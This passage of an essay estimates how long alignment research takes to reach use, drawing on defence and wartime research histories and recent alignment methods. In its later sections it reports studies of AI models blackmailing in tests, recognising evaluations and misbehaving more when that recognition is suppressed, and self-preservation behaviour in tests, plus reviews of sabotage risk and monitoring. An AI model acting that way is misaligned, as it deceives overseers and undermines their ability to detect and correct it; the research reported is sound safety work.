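### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending was worthwhile. Teams of military and civilian engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a howitzer. They looked for technology that earlier equipment had lacked, and traced it back to the people who first had the idea. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), counts 710 research "events", each running from a new idea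 to the first demonstration that it could work. A single component might depend on one event or a long chain of them.

About 91% of the 710 events were in technology and 9%, or about 64, were in science. The report distinguishes directed basic research, which starts from a practical problem, from undirected research, which starts from curiosity. Results of directed basic research took a median of nine years to enter the design of a weapon, while some results of undirected research took 20 years or more. Both figures rest on little evidence because so few of the events were in science. In 98% of the science events the scientist had a practical problem in mind, so the figure for undirected research can come from only a handful of cases.

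The nine years end when the new knowledge enters a design, before anyone can use the weapon. The C-141 cargo aircraft entered service three and a half years after its development contract. The Bullpup missile took about four years from the start of development to its first production run. If a funder adds four years for development, the median lag to use is about 13 years.

### Research that began after the weapon did

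Many of the events happened surprisingly late. About 41% of those behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II, came after development of the missile had begun. Across all the systems, 61% of events were attempts to meet the needs of a specific weapon. Engineers with a clearly defined need apparently found ideas that they could put to use within a few years.

These late events had short lags almost by definition, since an idea that took 15 years to mature could not have gone into a missile already in development. The percentages show that some ideas matured quickly, and that in some projects these supplied about half of the new technology. They do not count the ideas that engineers tried during development and had to abandon.

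Relying on late research was also risky. Development of the Lance, the Bullpup and the C-141 began after the department was assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. Project Hindsight concludes from the dates of the events that these assurances were wrong. Two naval mines, the Mark 56 and 57, had gone through an earlier prototype stage, and their events were spread more evenly over time. Systems without such a stage typically had three times as many unsolved problems when full development began.

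A weapon also needs all of its essential parts. The Minuteman II required about 50 advances over the Minuteman I. If a system needs five new parts, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready by the deadline, the system has only a 59% chance of being ready. An alignment method that combines several unfinished results would have the same problem, even if each result had a short typical lag.

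The designers of the first Polaris missile settled the main technical questions only in 1957, and the missile joined the fleet in 1960, years ahead of the original target. The tight deadline shortened the project partly by limiting it to what engineers already knew how to build, so the missile contained surprisingly little new technology.

### What a short window does to the figures

The Hindsight teams generally traced technology back only to about 1945, although they accepted a few scientific events from as early as 1935. Most of the systems entered development in the 1950s or early 1960s, so a lag of 30 years could hardly appear in the results.

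The wide agenda from the earlier calculations has a median lag of 24 years, and about 10% of its projects take less than 8. If researchers could see only the projects with lags under 20 years, they would find a median of 12 years, with 24% taking less than 8. By excluding slow projects, a short observation window more than doubles the apparent share of fast ones, which is a serious error for a funder with a near deadline.

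If the spread is the same as for the wide agenda and the window is 20 years, a reported median of nine years would correspond to a true median of about 12 years. The next table combines this correction with the four years needed to reach service, using the log-normal deadline with a median of eight years.

| Lag of directed basic research | Median | Chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|
| To weapon design, as reported | 9 years | 46% |
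| To service | 13 years | 34% |
| To service, corrected for a 20-year window | 16 years | 28% |

The correction could be too small, because Bullpup's development began in 1954 and a window that opens in 1945 allows a lag of at most nine years. It could also be too large. In a comparison of Hindsight with a rival study, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) notes that events became rarer towards the early edge of the window, which suggests that the teams did not miss many older ones. But old events are also harder to trace, and each team had only about three months per system.

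The 28% does not account for research that failed, because the teams started from finished weapons and worked backwards. The report defends this choice by arguing that failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, but engineers used its guidance and engine technology in later missiles, aircraft and submarines, so a funder could reasonably count it as a partial success. But the report gives no completion share, which made far more difference than the lag in the animal studies described earlier.

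### Looking back further

The US National Science Foundation funds basic research, so it had good reason to dislike Hindsight's results. It commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968), which examined five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules).

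Its researchers traced some of this work back to the 1850s. Their history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events they found were "non-mission" research, done without a particular application in mind. This research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

| Time before the innovation | Share of non-mission events | Share of mission-oriented events |
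|---|---|---|
| More than 30 years | 30% | 22% |
| 20 to 30 years | 40% | 16% |
| 10 to 20 years | 15% | 24% |
| Less than 10 years | 15% | 38% |

A 20-year window would have missed 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Interpolating in the table gives a median lag of roughly 25 years for non-mission events and 15 years for mission-oriented ones. With the wide agenda's spread and the same deadline, the chance of arriving in time is 16% for the non-mission lag and 30% for the mission-oriented lag.

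Despite its longer window, *TRACES* does not show that Hindsight was wrong, because the two studies addressed different questions. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, *TRACES* covered new civilian technologies, while Hindsight covered military equipment that mostly had predecessors. Improving an existing missile may need little new science, but the first video recorder depended on discoveries that nobody had yet turned into products. *TRACES* also examined only five innovations, all successful, and let each team decide what counted as non-mission research.

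A later study shows that the start point is largely a matter of choice. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, identified 134 important advances behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two portable missiles. Most came in the later stages of research and development. But they counted only improvements over each weapon's predecessor, and note that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory in the early 20th century. They reject the conclusion that basic research matters little, because later engineers need early exploration to draw on.

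As with drugs, the right lag to assume depends on how advanced a research agenda is. Hindsight's lags are the better guide for a method that already works, and the longer lags in *TRACES* are better for an agenda that still lacks its basic concepts.

### Twelve years to deliver a weapon

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, reports that the Department of Defense's major weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. This average measures programme delivery time, though it is easy to mistake for a research lag. GAO expects it to rise, because several programmes have delayed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates.

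The 12 years measure procurement rather than research, and include negotiating contracts, building prototypes, testing them and setting up production. A funder who added them to Hindsight's nine years would get 21 years and cut the estimated chance of arriving in time from 46% to 20%, mostly because of work that an alignment method does not need. The sum would also count some work twice, since weapon programmes often finish developing their technology after they officially begin.

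The department has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which is meant to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. GAO reviewed eight programmes currently on the route and found that seven still had technology that needed more development. Some programmes have left the route without producing anything that troops could use.

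GAO recommends that programmes on the fast route start only with mature technology, or develop the immature parts separately. Hindsight described much the same problem in 1969. A five-year schedule can make people skip steps or choose easier designs, but it does not make unfinished technology work. If researchers promise a result in five years, a funder should ask which parts already exist.

### Research that had to help win the war

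In June 1940 the United States set up a committee of scientists, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, to develop weapons. A year later it became part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Bush and his colleagues strongly preferred projects whose results troops could use in the war then under way. In 1940, for example, Bush turned down a proposal by the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a fast computing machine, because it was a long-range project and more urgent work needed the same people.

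One of the office's best-known successes was the proximity fuze, a tiny radio inside an artillery shell that detonates the shell near its target. Until then, anti-aircraft gunners had to estimate the time of the explosion in advance, and they usually missed.

A group under the physicist Merle Tuve started work on the fuze in August 1940. In a test in January 1942 about half of the fuzes worked, and the Navy went ahead with production. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser USS Helena used the new shells to shoot down a Japanese aircraft near Guadalcanal. The lag from the start of the American project to first use in combat was about two years and five months.

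Wartime research was fast partly because researchers accepted a low standard of reliability, which not every field can do. Accepting a fuze with a 50% failure rate saved a good deal of time, and it made sense for anti-aircraft shells because gunners fire many of them and a dud wastes only one. An alignment method that fails half the time could be much less useful, particularly if nobody can tell when it has failed.

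American commanders held the fuze back from use against ground troops until December 1944 because they feared that the Germans would recover an unexploded shell and copy its fuze. The lag for this use was four years and four months, and almost two of those years came after the fuze had been shown to work at sea.

Tuve's group built on earlier work. British researchers had worked on radio fuzes and shared their designs in September 1940. Manufacturers had made miniature vacuum tubes for hearing aids, which gave the group a starting point for tubes that could survive being fired from a gun. The three-electrode tube, which made compact radio sets possible, dates from 1906, about 36 years before the fuze's first success in combat. The war greatly shortened the last stage of the fuze's development, but the earlier stages had moved at an ordinary pace.

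### The bomb Germany did not expect in time

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the autumn of 1939 the German army was sponsoring research on its uses. Early in 1942 army officials concluded that a nuclear weapon would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of most of the work. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg and several colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later recalled being told that he could not count on a bomb for three or four years. Germany continued a modest research programme, mainly on reactors, and never made a full-scale effort to build a bomb.

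The estimate was reasonable. The United States began a full-scale effort, the Manhattan Project, in 1942. The project spent about $2 billion, employed over 100,000 people and did not have to build its factories under air attack, but it did not test its first bomb until 16 July 1945, about three years after Speer's meeting and ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Even an equally large German programme would probably have been too late.

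Historians still disagree about how well the German physicists understood bomb design and how much they wanted to build a bomb. The decision not to go further makes sense either way, because officials faced a lag of at least three years, expected the war to end sooner, and had other uses for scarce labour and materials.

American leaders had similar information about the lag but made the opposite choice, partly because they faced a different deadline. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and could not know that its programme was so small. They also had far more resources, so they could take on a project with a substantial risk of arriving late. The bomb was not ready before the war in Europe ended, but the United States used it against Japan in August 1945.

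Other late wartime projects kept their value for different reasons. The US Army ordered ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1943 to calculate how to aim artillery. Its builders finished it only after Japan had surrendered, and its first major job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. It contributed nothing to the war but was very useful afterwards. A war is an imperfect model of an alignment deadline because the winning side survives and can find new uses for late results.

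### How far a deadline can shorten a lag

The proximity fuze is good evidence that a new device can go from the start of a project to use in under three years when most of the science exists and money is plentiful. The Manhattan Project is more impressive, because it produced a working bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Both projects are famous because they worked, so neither shows the typical wartime lag.

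Some important projects did not succeed before the war ended. Hundreds of American and British chemists tried and failed to find a practical way to synthesise penicillin during the war, and no one completed a planned synthesis until 1957. Doctors had large supplies by 1944 only because other researchers had learned to grow the mould on an industrial scale. Both groups' work was equally urgent, but the chemists faced a much harder scientific problem.

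Wartime lags also look short because officials like Bush turned away slow projects. If a research office could identify the fastest tenth of the wide agenda's projects in advance and kept only those, the median lag would fall from 24 years to 6, and the chance of arriving in time would rise from 17% to about 67%, without anyone working faster. If the office instead kept every project and halved all the lags, the median would fall to 12 years and the chance would rise to only 36%.

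No real office can choose so accurately, but the comparison shows why short wartime lags are hard to interpret. They could come from faster work, better selection of projects, or both. A funder choosing among many agendas can benefit from better selection, but a researcher committed to one slow agenda benefits only if the work itself can go faster.

The Manhattan Project used another method, which does speed up work towards a single goal. Nobody knew which way of producing bomb material would succeed, so its leaders developed several at once, including different methods of enriching uranium and a route through plutonium. If each of four independent routes has a 30% chance of being ready in time, the chance that at least one will be is 76%. The gain is smaller if all four depend on the same unproven idea, and the method helps little when researchers cannot yet think of one plausible route.

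Concentrating on quick results also has a drawback that appears later. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, Bush warned that the war had diverted scientists from fundamental questions to applying what they already knew. Doing this for a few years is easy to justify if the deadline is certain to fall within that time. But a funder who puts everything into quick projects and then finds that the deadline is 20 years away will have neglected slow research that could have been ready by then.

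## Estimating the lag of an alignment agenda

Medical and defence lags include clinical trials, factories and procurement contracts, which an alignment method mostly does not need. A funder can do better by estimating the steps that a particular agenda still has to complete:

1. Choose the start and end points.
2. Split the path between them into stages.
3. Give each stage a range of durations.
4. Estimate the chance of failure at each stage, so that the result also covers projects that never reach use.
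5. Check the total against the lags of earlier alignment ideas.

A sensible end point for the lag is the day a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) first uses the result to train a model it releases or to evaluate one before release. A published paper changes nothing until a developer acts on it, and developers sometimes publish a method only after using it, so a funder who stops counting at publication can underestimate or overestimate the lag.

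### From first paper to first use

Most AI assistants are taught how to behave using a method that learns from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The agent learned from these answers to play Atari games and control simulated robots, although people had judged less than 1% of what it did. By 2020 OpenAI researchers were using the method to train language models to summarise text.

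In January 2022, OpenAI made models trained on human feedback the default for its paying customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. The lag from the 2017 paper was four years and seven months.

Even this well-documented case has an unclear end point. OpenAI had offered an earlier version since January 2021, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the company had trained it only on examples of good answers, not on comparisons between them. The models of January 2022 used a "slightly different" method from the published one. A strict funder might use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the end point, which would make the lag five years and five months.

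*Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements about harmful answers with an AI system's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles. One aim was to save time by letting developers change the principles without collecting new human labels. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, released Claude to the public the following March, and published the principles behind it in May. The lag from paper to product was about three months, not counting the research done before the paper.

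Interpretability tools took longer. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that separates another network's internal activity into "features", each ideally matching one recognisable concept. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere first showed in autumn 2023 that this worked on small language models. Two years later, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reported the company's first use of such interpretability research to evaluate a model before release.

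Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail activated some features that apparently represented the situation as artificial. When researchers suppressed those features, the model said less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, lists sparse autoencoders among the tools the company used on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Measuring the lag to that model makes it a little longer, but still less than three years.

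Anthropic repaired the blackmail problem faster. It published the failure in June 2025 and, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, trained every production model with methods that teach the reasons behind good behaviour. The lag is five months if measured from the published failure, but negative if measured from the paper on the methods, which Anthropic did not publish until May 2026.

Some ideas have no documented use yet. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on documents explaining a set of written principles, then on examples of good behaviour. On two openly available models, this reduced harmful behaviour in tests of self-preservation from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. No developer has said that it uses this exact procedure, but Anthropic trains its products on documents about Claude's principles, so a funder who defined the idea more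 broadly would count it as used before the paper appeared.

| Idea | Start | First documented use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017, paper | January 2022, OpenAI's default models | 4.6 years |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022, paper | March 2023, Claude | 3 months |
| Sparse autoencoders and related tools | Autumn 2023, papers | September 2025, evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 years |
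| Training on reasons | June 2025, published failure | November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Model spec midtraining | May 2026, paper | None | 7 months so far |
| ARC's explanations of neural networks | November 2022, paper | None | 4 years so far |
| Agent foundations | December 2014, research agenda | None | 12 years so far |

Learning from human preferences probably took the longest of the four adopted ideas because there was no assistant to use it on in 2017. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 language model in June 2020, and the lag from then was only 19 months. The later training methods improved on a technique that developers already used, and there were already products to use them on. Their lags resemble those of the improved missiles in Project Hindsight and are a poor guide to the lag of an agenda that has no predecessor in use.

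### Counting ideas that are still unused

The four adopted ideas have a median lag of just over a year. This understates the agenda's lag because it leaves out the three ideas that have not yet been adopted. Counting those three as permanent failures would overstate it, since a seven-month-old idea has had little time to be adopted.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before all its patients have recovered or died. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it and then removes it from the count. Applied to the seven ideas, it gives:

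| Time since start | Ideas still in the count | Event | Share still unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 | Constitutional AI reaches use | 86% |
| 5 months | 6 | Training on reasons reaches use | 71% |
| 7 months | 5 | Model spec midtraining leaves the count | 71% |
| 2 years | 4 | Interpretability tools reach use | 54% |
| 4 years | 3 | ARC's work leaves the count | 54% |
| 4.6 years | 2 | Learning from preferences reaches use | 27% |

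At two years, for example, one of the four remaining ideas reaches use, so the unused share falls to three quarters of 71%. The estimated median lag is 4.6 years, when the share first drops below half. This is about four times the median for the adopted ideas alone.

With the earlier log-normal deadline (median 8 years, σ = 0.8), the estimated chance of arriving in time is 93% using only the adopted ideas. Using the full table, it is 66%, plus whatever the last 27% of ideas might add after the first 4.6 years.

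Seven hand-picked ideas are not enough for a serious estimate, and these seven are unusually well known. The method also assumes that ideas that leave the count have the same prospects as ideas of the same age that remain. This is doubtful for ARC's work, since one of its staff expects to wait years before testing some of the parts. A proper study would follow every alignment method published in, say, 2018, including the forgotten ones, as the 2003 study did for promising medical findings.

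### Adding up the stages

Consider again the hypothetical test that reveals whether an AI system is hiding its aims. Its inventors have an idea but no working demonstration. The end point is the first time a frontier developer uses the test in deciding whether to release a model. A funder might make these guesses:

| Stage | Fast (25% chance) | Typical (50%) | Slow (25%) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
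| Convincing result on a small model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 50% |
| Reliable result on a frontier model | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 60% |
| Adoption in release decisions | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 80% |

Each stage's durations describe only projects that get through it, and its chance of success is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. If the stages are independent, the median total duration is about five years, and about two thirds of the projects take between four and seven years. Averaging the survival curve over all 27 combinations of durations gives a 66% chance of arriving in time.

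The three chances of success multiply to a completion share of 24%, which reduces the 66% to 16%. In this example, the risk of failure matters far more than the risk of delay. The funder would clearly gain more by spending money on doubling the chance of getting through the first stage than on halving the durations.

The fastest possible total is 2.5 years. If each stage independently has a one in four chance of being fast, all three are fast in only one project in 64, so a funder who gives the fast total a one in four chance would overestimate it. One in four would be right if a single cause, such as the difficulty of the problem, governed all three stages. Then a quarter of projects would take 2.5 years, half would take five, and a quarter would take 11.

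This raises the chance of arriving before the deadline only from 66% to 68% if the deadline is log-normal, but from 5% to 25% if it is fixed just after year three. The funder should therefore ask whether the same difficulty could delay every stage, especially if the deadline is close.

The dated cases are a rough check on the guesses above. Learning from human preferences took about three years to go from games to useful summaries of text, and another 16 months to reach customers. Interpretability tools took two years to go from small models to a frontier developer's evaluation. The guesses are similar, and the five-year median is close to the 4.6 years from the full table. An estimate of 18 months for the whole path would need a specific justification, such as a working method that the project only has to adapt.

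### What makes adoption quick

Alignment researchers at a frontier developer can put a method into a product without persuading another organisation to license it. Anthropic says its standard process is now to identify the likely cause of a fault, test that explanation, improve a remedy against a test that does not resemble the training, and then apply the remedy to a large training run. The company did much of this work on smaller models with a quick form of fine-tuning, so its researchers could compare many versions of a dataset.

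Adopting an alignment method can also take little computing power and data. OpenAI's human-feedback training used less than 2% as much of both as the original training of GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This improvement gave the company a commercial reason to adopt the method as well as a safety reason.

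Some alignment methods do not help sell a product. OpenAI warned that developers are less likely to adopt techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about, and it calls this loss of performance an alignment tax. It reduced the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into fine-tuning. A test for hidden aims might have a much larger tax if its main effect were to delay profitable releases. For such a test, the estimates of six months to two years for adoption and an 80% chance that a developer adopts it at all could both be too optimistic.

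If every leading developer needs the method, a lag estimate that ends when one company uses it is also too short. Anthropic cautions that its results may depend on its own training systems, and that details it has not documented may matter at other companies. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of adopting a test, the chance that all three do is 51%. Competition might raise that chance by making developers copy one another, or lower it if the first adopter treats the method as a trade secret.

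### Use is not success

A developer can adopt a method long before anyone knows whether it prevents the harm it was designed for. The first repair for blackmail reached customers in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worked well in a test that closely resembled the model's training. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months later and had the broader training on reasons. A funder who measured the lag only up to the first repair would have recorded a success too early.

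Anthropic does not think the broader training would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of training rewarded cheating. It also acknowledges that its audits could not rule out Opus 4.5 taking catastrophic action in an untested situation.

Outside reviewers have reached a similar view of Anthropic's safety case as a whole. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Some of the report's claims concern what the models can do, and others concern whether they have serious undetected misalignment. Among its limitations, the report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, the problem that the interpretability work on Sonnet 4.5 had exposed.

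Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

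This was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact it, but did neither. Its main conclusion is consistent with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which a year earlier had agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities.

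By October 2026, Anthropic had been using interpretability tools in its evaluations for a year and had been training models on reasons for almost as long. Both count as finished in the table of lags, yet METR did not think alignment training was the main reason for the low risk. Limited capabilities also provide protection, but it disappears as models improve, and an alignment method has to work on those more capable models.

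A funder can allow for this by also multiplying by the chance that the method, once in use, would prevent the harm it targets. If that chance is 50% for the hypothetical test, its 16% chance of being in use before the deadline becomes an 8% chance of being in use and working. The 50% is a guess. Tests on current models can inform it, but they cannot show how the method would perform on a system that can recognise when it is being tested and behave differently otherwise.

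### Work that more people cannot speed up

All four adopted ideas are methods that researchers could try on existing models. Nate Soares, president of the research nonprofit MIRI, argues that alignment may also need conceptual work that takes a long time whatever the staffing. He illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years divide into pieces that take one person five years each, and many people can work on these at the same time.
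- 100 person-years divide into four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can work on the four, but nobody can finish any of them sooner by adding staff.

Forty people working efficiently would finish in 25 years. Twenty people would need 50 years, but 400 people would still need 25, because the four long pieces can't be finished any sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, the research is finished a year early. Soares argues that work which brings AGI two years closer would then be fatal, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible research.

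He thinks studying the behaviour of current models is the easiest part to divide among many people, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is the hardest. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the existing theory but less attached to it, finds a better starting point. If a field had to do this three times, five years would not be enough, however many people joined.

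One of Soares's examples is general relativity. Einstein had the central idea in 1907 and completed the theory in 1915. Three such breakthroughs in sequence would take 24 years, close to the 25 in the toy model. But Soares chose that figure for illustration, and a few famous theories are not enough to establish how long such work usually takes.

Critics of the argument reply that mathematics and theoretical physics are unusually hard to divide among many people, while engineering often speeds up when more people join, as it did during the Second World War. Soares's side answers that engineers need to know roughly what they are building, and that nobody yet knows how to align a very powerful system even in principle. The wartime record partly supports each side, since extra staff sped up the atomic bomb but did not produce synthetic penicillin in time.

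A stronger objection is that alignment may not need a deep theory. Researchers might develop practical methods that align each generation of AI well enough to use it to help align the next. The four long pieces would then be unnecessary, and only the divisible work would remain. Soares's model cannot be used to settle the disagreement, because it assumes that the long pieces are necessary.

If they are necessary, the log-normal curve gives the agenda a chance of finishing early that it does not have. Suppose a funder of agent foundations uses the 28 years of scientific groundwork behind new drugs as the median lag, with the wide agenda's spread (σ = 0.85). Under the usual deadline, a project that succeeds has a 14% chance of arriving in time. The curve has 45% of successful projects finishing within 25 years, and these account for 13 of the 14 percentage points.

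Now suppose no project can finish in under 25 years, so the faster ones each take exactly 25. There is a 7.7% chance that the deadline has not passed by then. The faster 45% of projects therefore contribute 0.45 × 7.7%, or about 3.5 percentage points, and the slower ones still contribute 1.2 points. The total falls from 14% to 5%, so the minimum lag removes two thirds of the agenda's chance of arriving in time.

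| Median time to the deadline | Log-normal lag with no minimum | Same lag with a 25-year minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5% | 0.6% |
| 8 years | 14% | 5% |
| 24 years | 45% | 33% |

The minimum lag matters most when the deadline is near. With a median deadline of four years, it removes almost nine tenths of the chance that the research arrives in time, but with a median of 24 years it removes only about a quarter. Shorter minimums reduce the chance less. With the eight-year median, a minimum of 10 years would leave a 12% chance, and one of 15 years would leave 9%.

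Nobody knows whether agent foundations has such a minimum, so the funder should average over both possibilities. Giving equal weight to Soares's 25-year minimum and the curve without a minimum would put the chance of arrival at about 9%, with three quarters of that coming from the latter.

A funder can estimate a real agenda's minimum lag by asking its researchers which steps must happen in order and the shortest time each could plausibly take, then adding up those times. For the hypothetical test, the total is 2.5 years. If the total for a theoretical agenda is 15 years, hiring more people for the same plan will not bring the lag below 15. That would require a different route that avoids some of the steps, or researchers, perhaps including AI systems, who can complete each step faster.

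## When AI progress shortens both the deadline and the lag

The formula for the arrival chance treats the lag and the deadline as independent, but in alignment they probably aren't. AI systems that can do research would bring the deadline nearer by helping to build their successors, and they could also do some of the alignment research. The lag could therefore shrink just when time is short, but this is only partly good news for slow agendas.

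Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall in year 6 or year 18, and a slow agenda is equally likely to need 10 years or 30. If the two are independent, the research arrives in time only if the lag is 10 years and the deadline is year 18, which has a 25% chance. Now suppose that fast AI progress causes both the early deadline and the short lag. The 10-year lag then always comes with the year-6 deadline and the 30-year lag with the year-18 deadline, so the research is always late. The chance that it arrives in time drops from 25% to zero, even though the odds of each lag and each deadline are unchanged.

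If AI also halves every lag, the agenda needs 5 years when the deadline is in year 6 and 15 years when the deadline is in year 18, so the research now always arrives in time.

AI progress shortens the typical lag, which helps every agenda. It also makes lag and deadline positively correlated, so short lags tend to occur when the deadline is short. This hurts a slow agenda, because even its short lags are too long to meet those deadlines.

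### The corrected formula

If the lag and the deadline are log-normal and their logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the arrival chance is:

P = Φ( ln(median T / median L) / √(σT² + σL² − 2ρσTσL) )

Engineers add the last term when stress and strength rise and fall together. A positive ρ makes the denominator smaller. Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress moves both dates in the same direction, so much of it cancels out when the funder estimates which will come first. A slow agenda needs an unusually favorable gap between the two dates, which is less likely when the gap varies less.

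The next table uses the same deadline as before, with a median of 8 years and a σ of 0.8.

| Agenda | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, median lag 24 years | 22% | 17% | 9% |
| Narrow, median lag 24 years | 13% | 10% | 6% |
| Wide, median lag halved to 12 years | 39% | 36% | 31% |
| Quick, median lag 3 years | 84% | 87% | 92% |

A correlation of 0.5 between the deadline and the lag lowers the wide agenda's chance of arriving in time from 17% to 9%. At the same correlation, halving the median lag from 24 years to 12 raises the chance to 31%, and shortening it to about 17 years is enough to bring the chance back to 17%. The quick agenda benefits from a positive correlation even without a speed-up, because its unusually long lags then tend to occur when the deadline is late.

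Few people have an opinion about ρ, but a funder can estimate it by asking how the lag would change if the deadline were known. At ρ = 0.5, the wide agenda's median lag would be about 17 years for a deadline in year 4 and about 35 years for one in year 16. If halving the time to the deadline also halved the lag, ρ would be about 0.94, and the wide agenda would have practically no chance, because its lag would be about three times the time available whether the deadline came early or late.

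Some evidence points to a positive correlation. Alarming progress draws people into alignment work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up after a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. But Forethought expects late deadlines to come with a slower final stretch and more time to use AI researchers, which would pair short lags with late deadlines. A modest positive ρ seems the best guess, though nobody has measured it.

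The wide agenda's 24-year lag comes from medical research done without AI researchers, so a funder who uses that figure should shorten it and also account for the correlation between the lag and the deadline. Lags from recent alignment work already include some help from AI, so shortening them by the full speed-up would count that help twice.

### Where AI has already sped up research

The largest measured speed-up relevant to theoretical alignment work is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

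Before this, mathematicians resolved famous conjectures very slowly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that half of them remain unproved after about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve one problem from a list of 100 about every year and a half. The recent pace is roughly a hundred times faster, but the two lists were chosen differently, and part of the increase may come from problems that happened to suit the new models.

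The speed-up is also very uneven. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had posed to a single unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems posed, and that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. The model made no reported progress on most of the 4,000 problems.

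Even such an uneven speed-up is valuable for a slow agenda. Suppose AI finishes 6% of the wide agenda's projects almost at once and does nothing for the rest. The median lag falls only from 24 years to about 22.5, but the chance of arriving in time rises from 17% to 22%, because all of the improvement is in the fast tail of the lag distribution.

Mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely. Much of agent foundations consists of working out what to state, so the number of solved problems is weak evidence of how fast AI could do that.

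In other fields, a clear goal does not guarantee a speed-up. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared discovery rates before and after January 2026. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, such as the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware, even though AI could try to raise the score on each.

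METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding security flaws, and that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. The finding may also be out of date. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a huge jump by OpenAI's newer model on a test of speeding up a small language model's training, one of the tasks where METR had seen only modest contributions from AI.

In open-ended research the gains are smaller. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and often missed the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review its own research would not reliably fix these problems.

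However, scores on such tasks are rising quickly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) published a similar test in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and the leading models averaged 65%. In November the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) still answers no, based on early evidence from a separate test.

### How much AI helps alignment researchers

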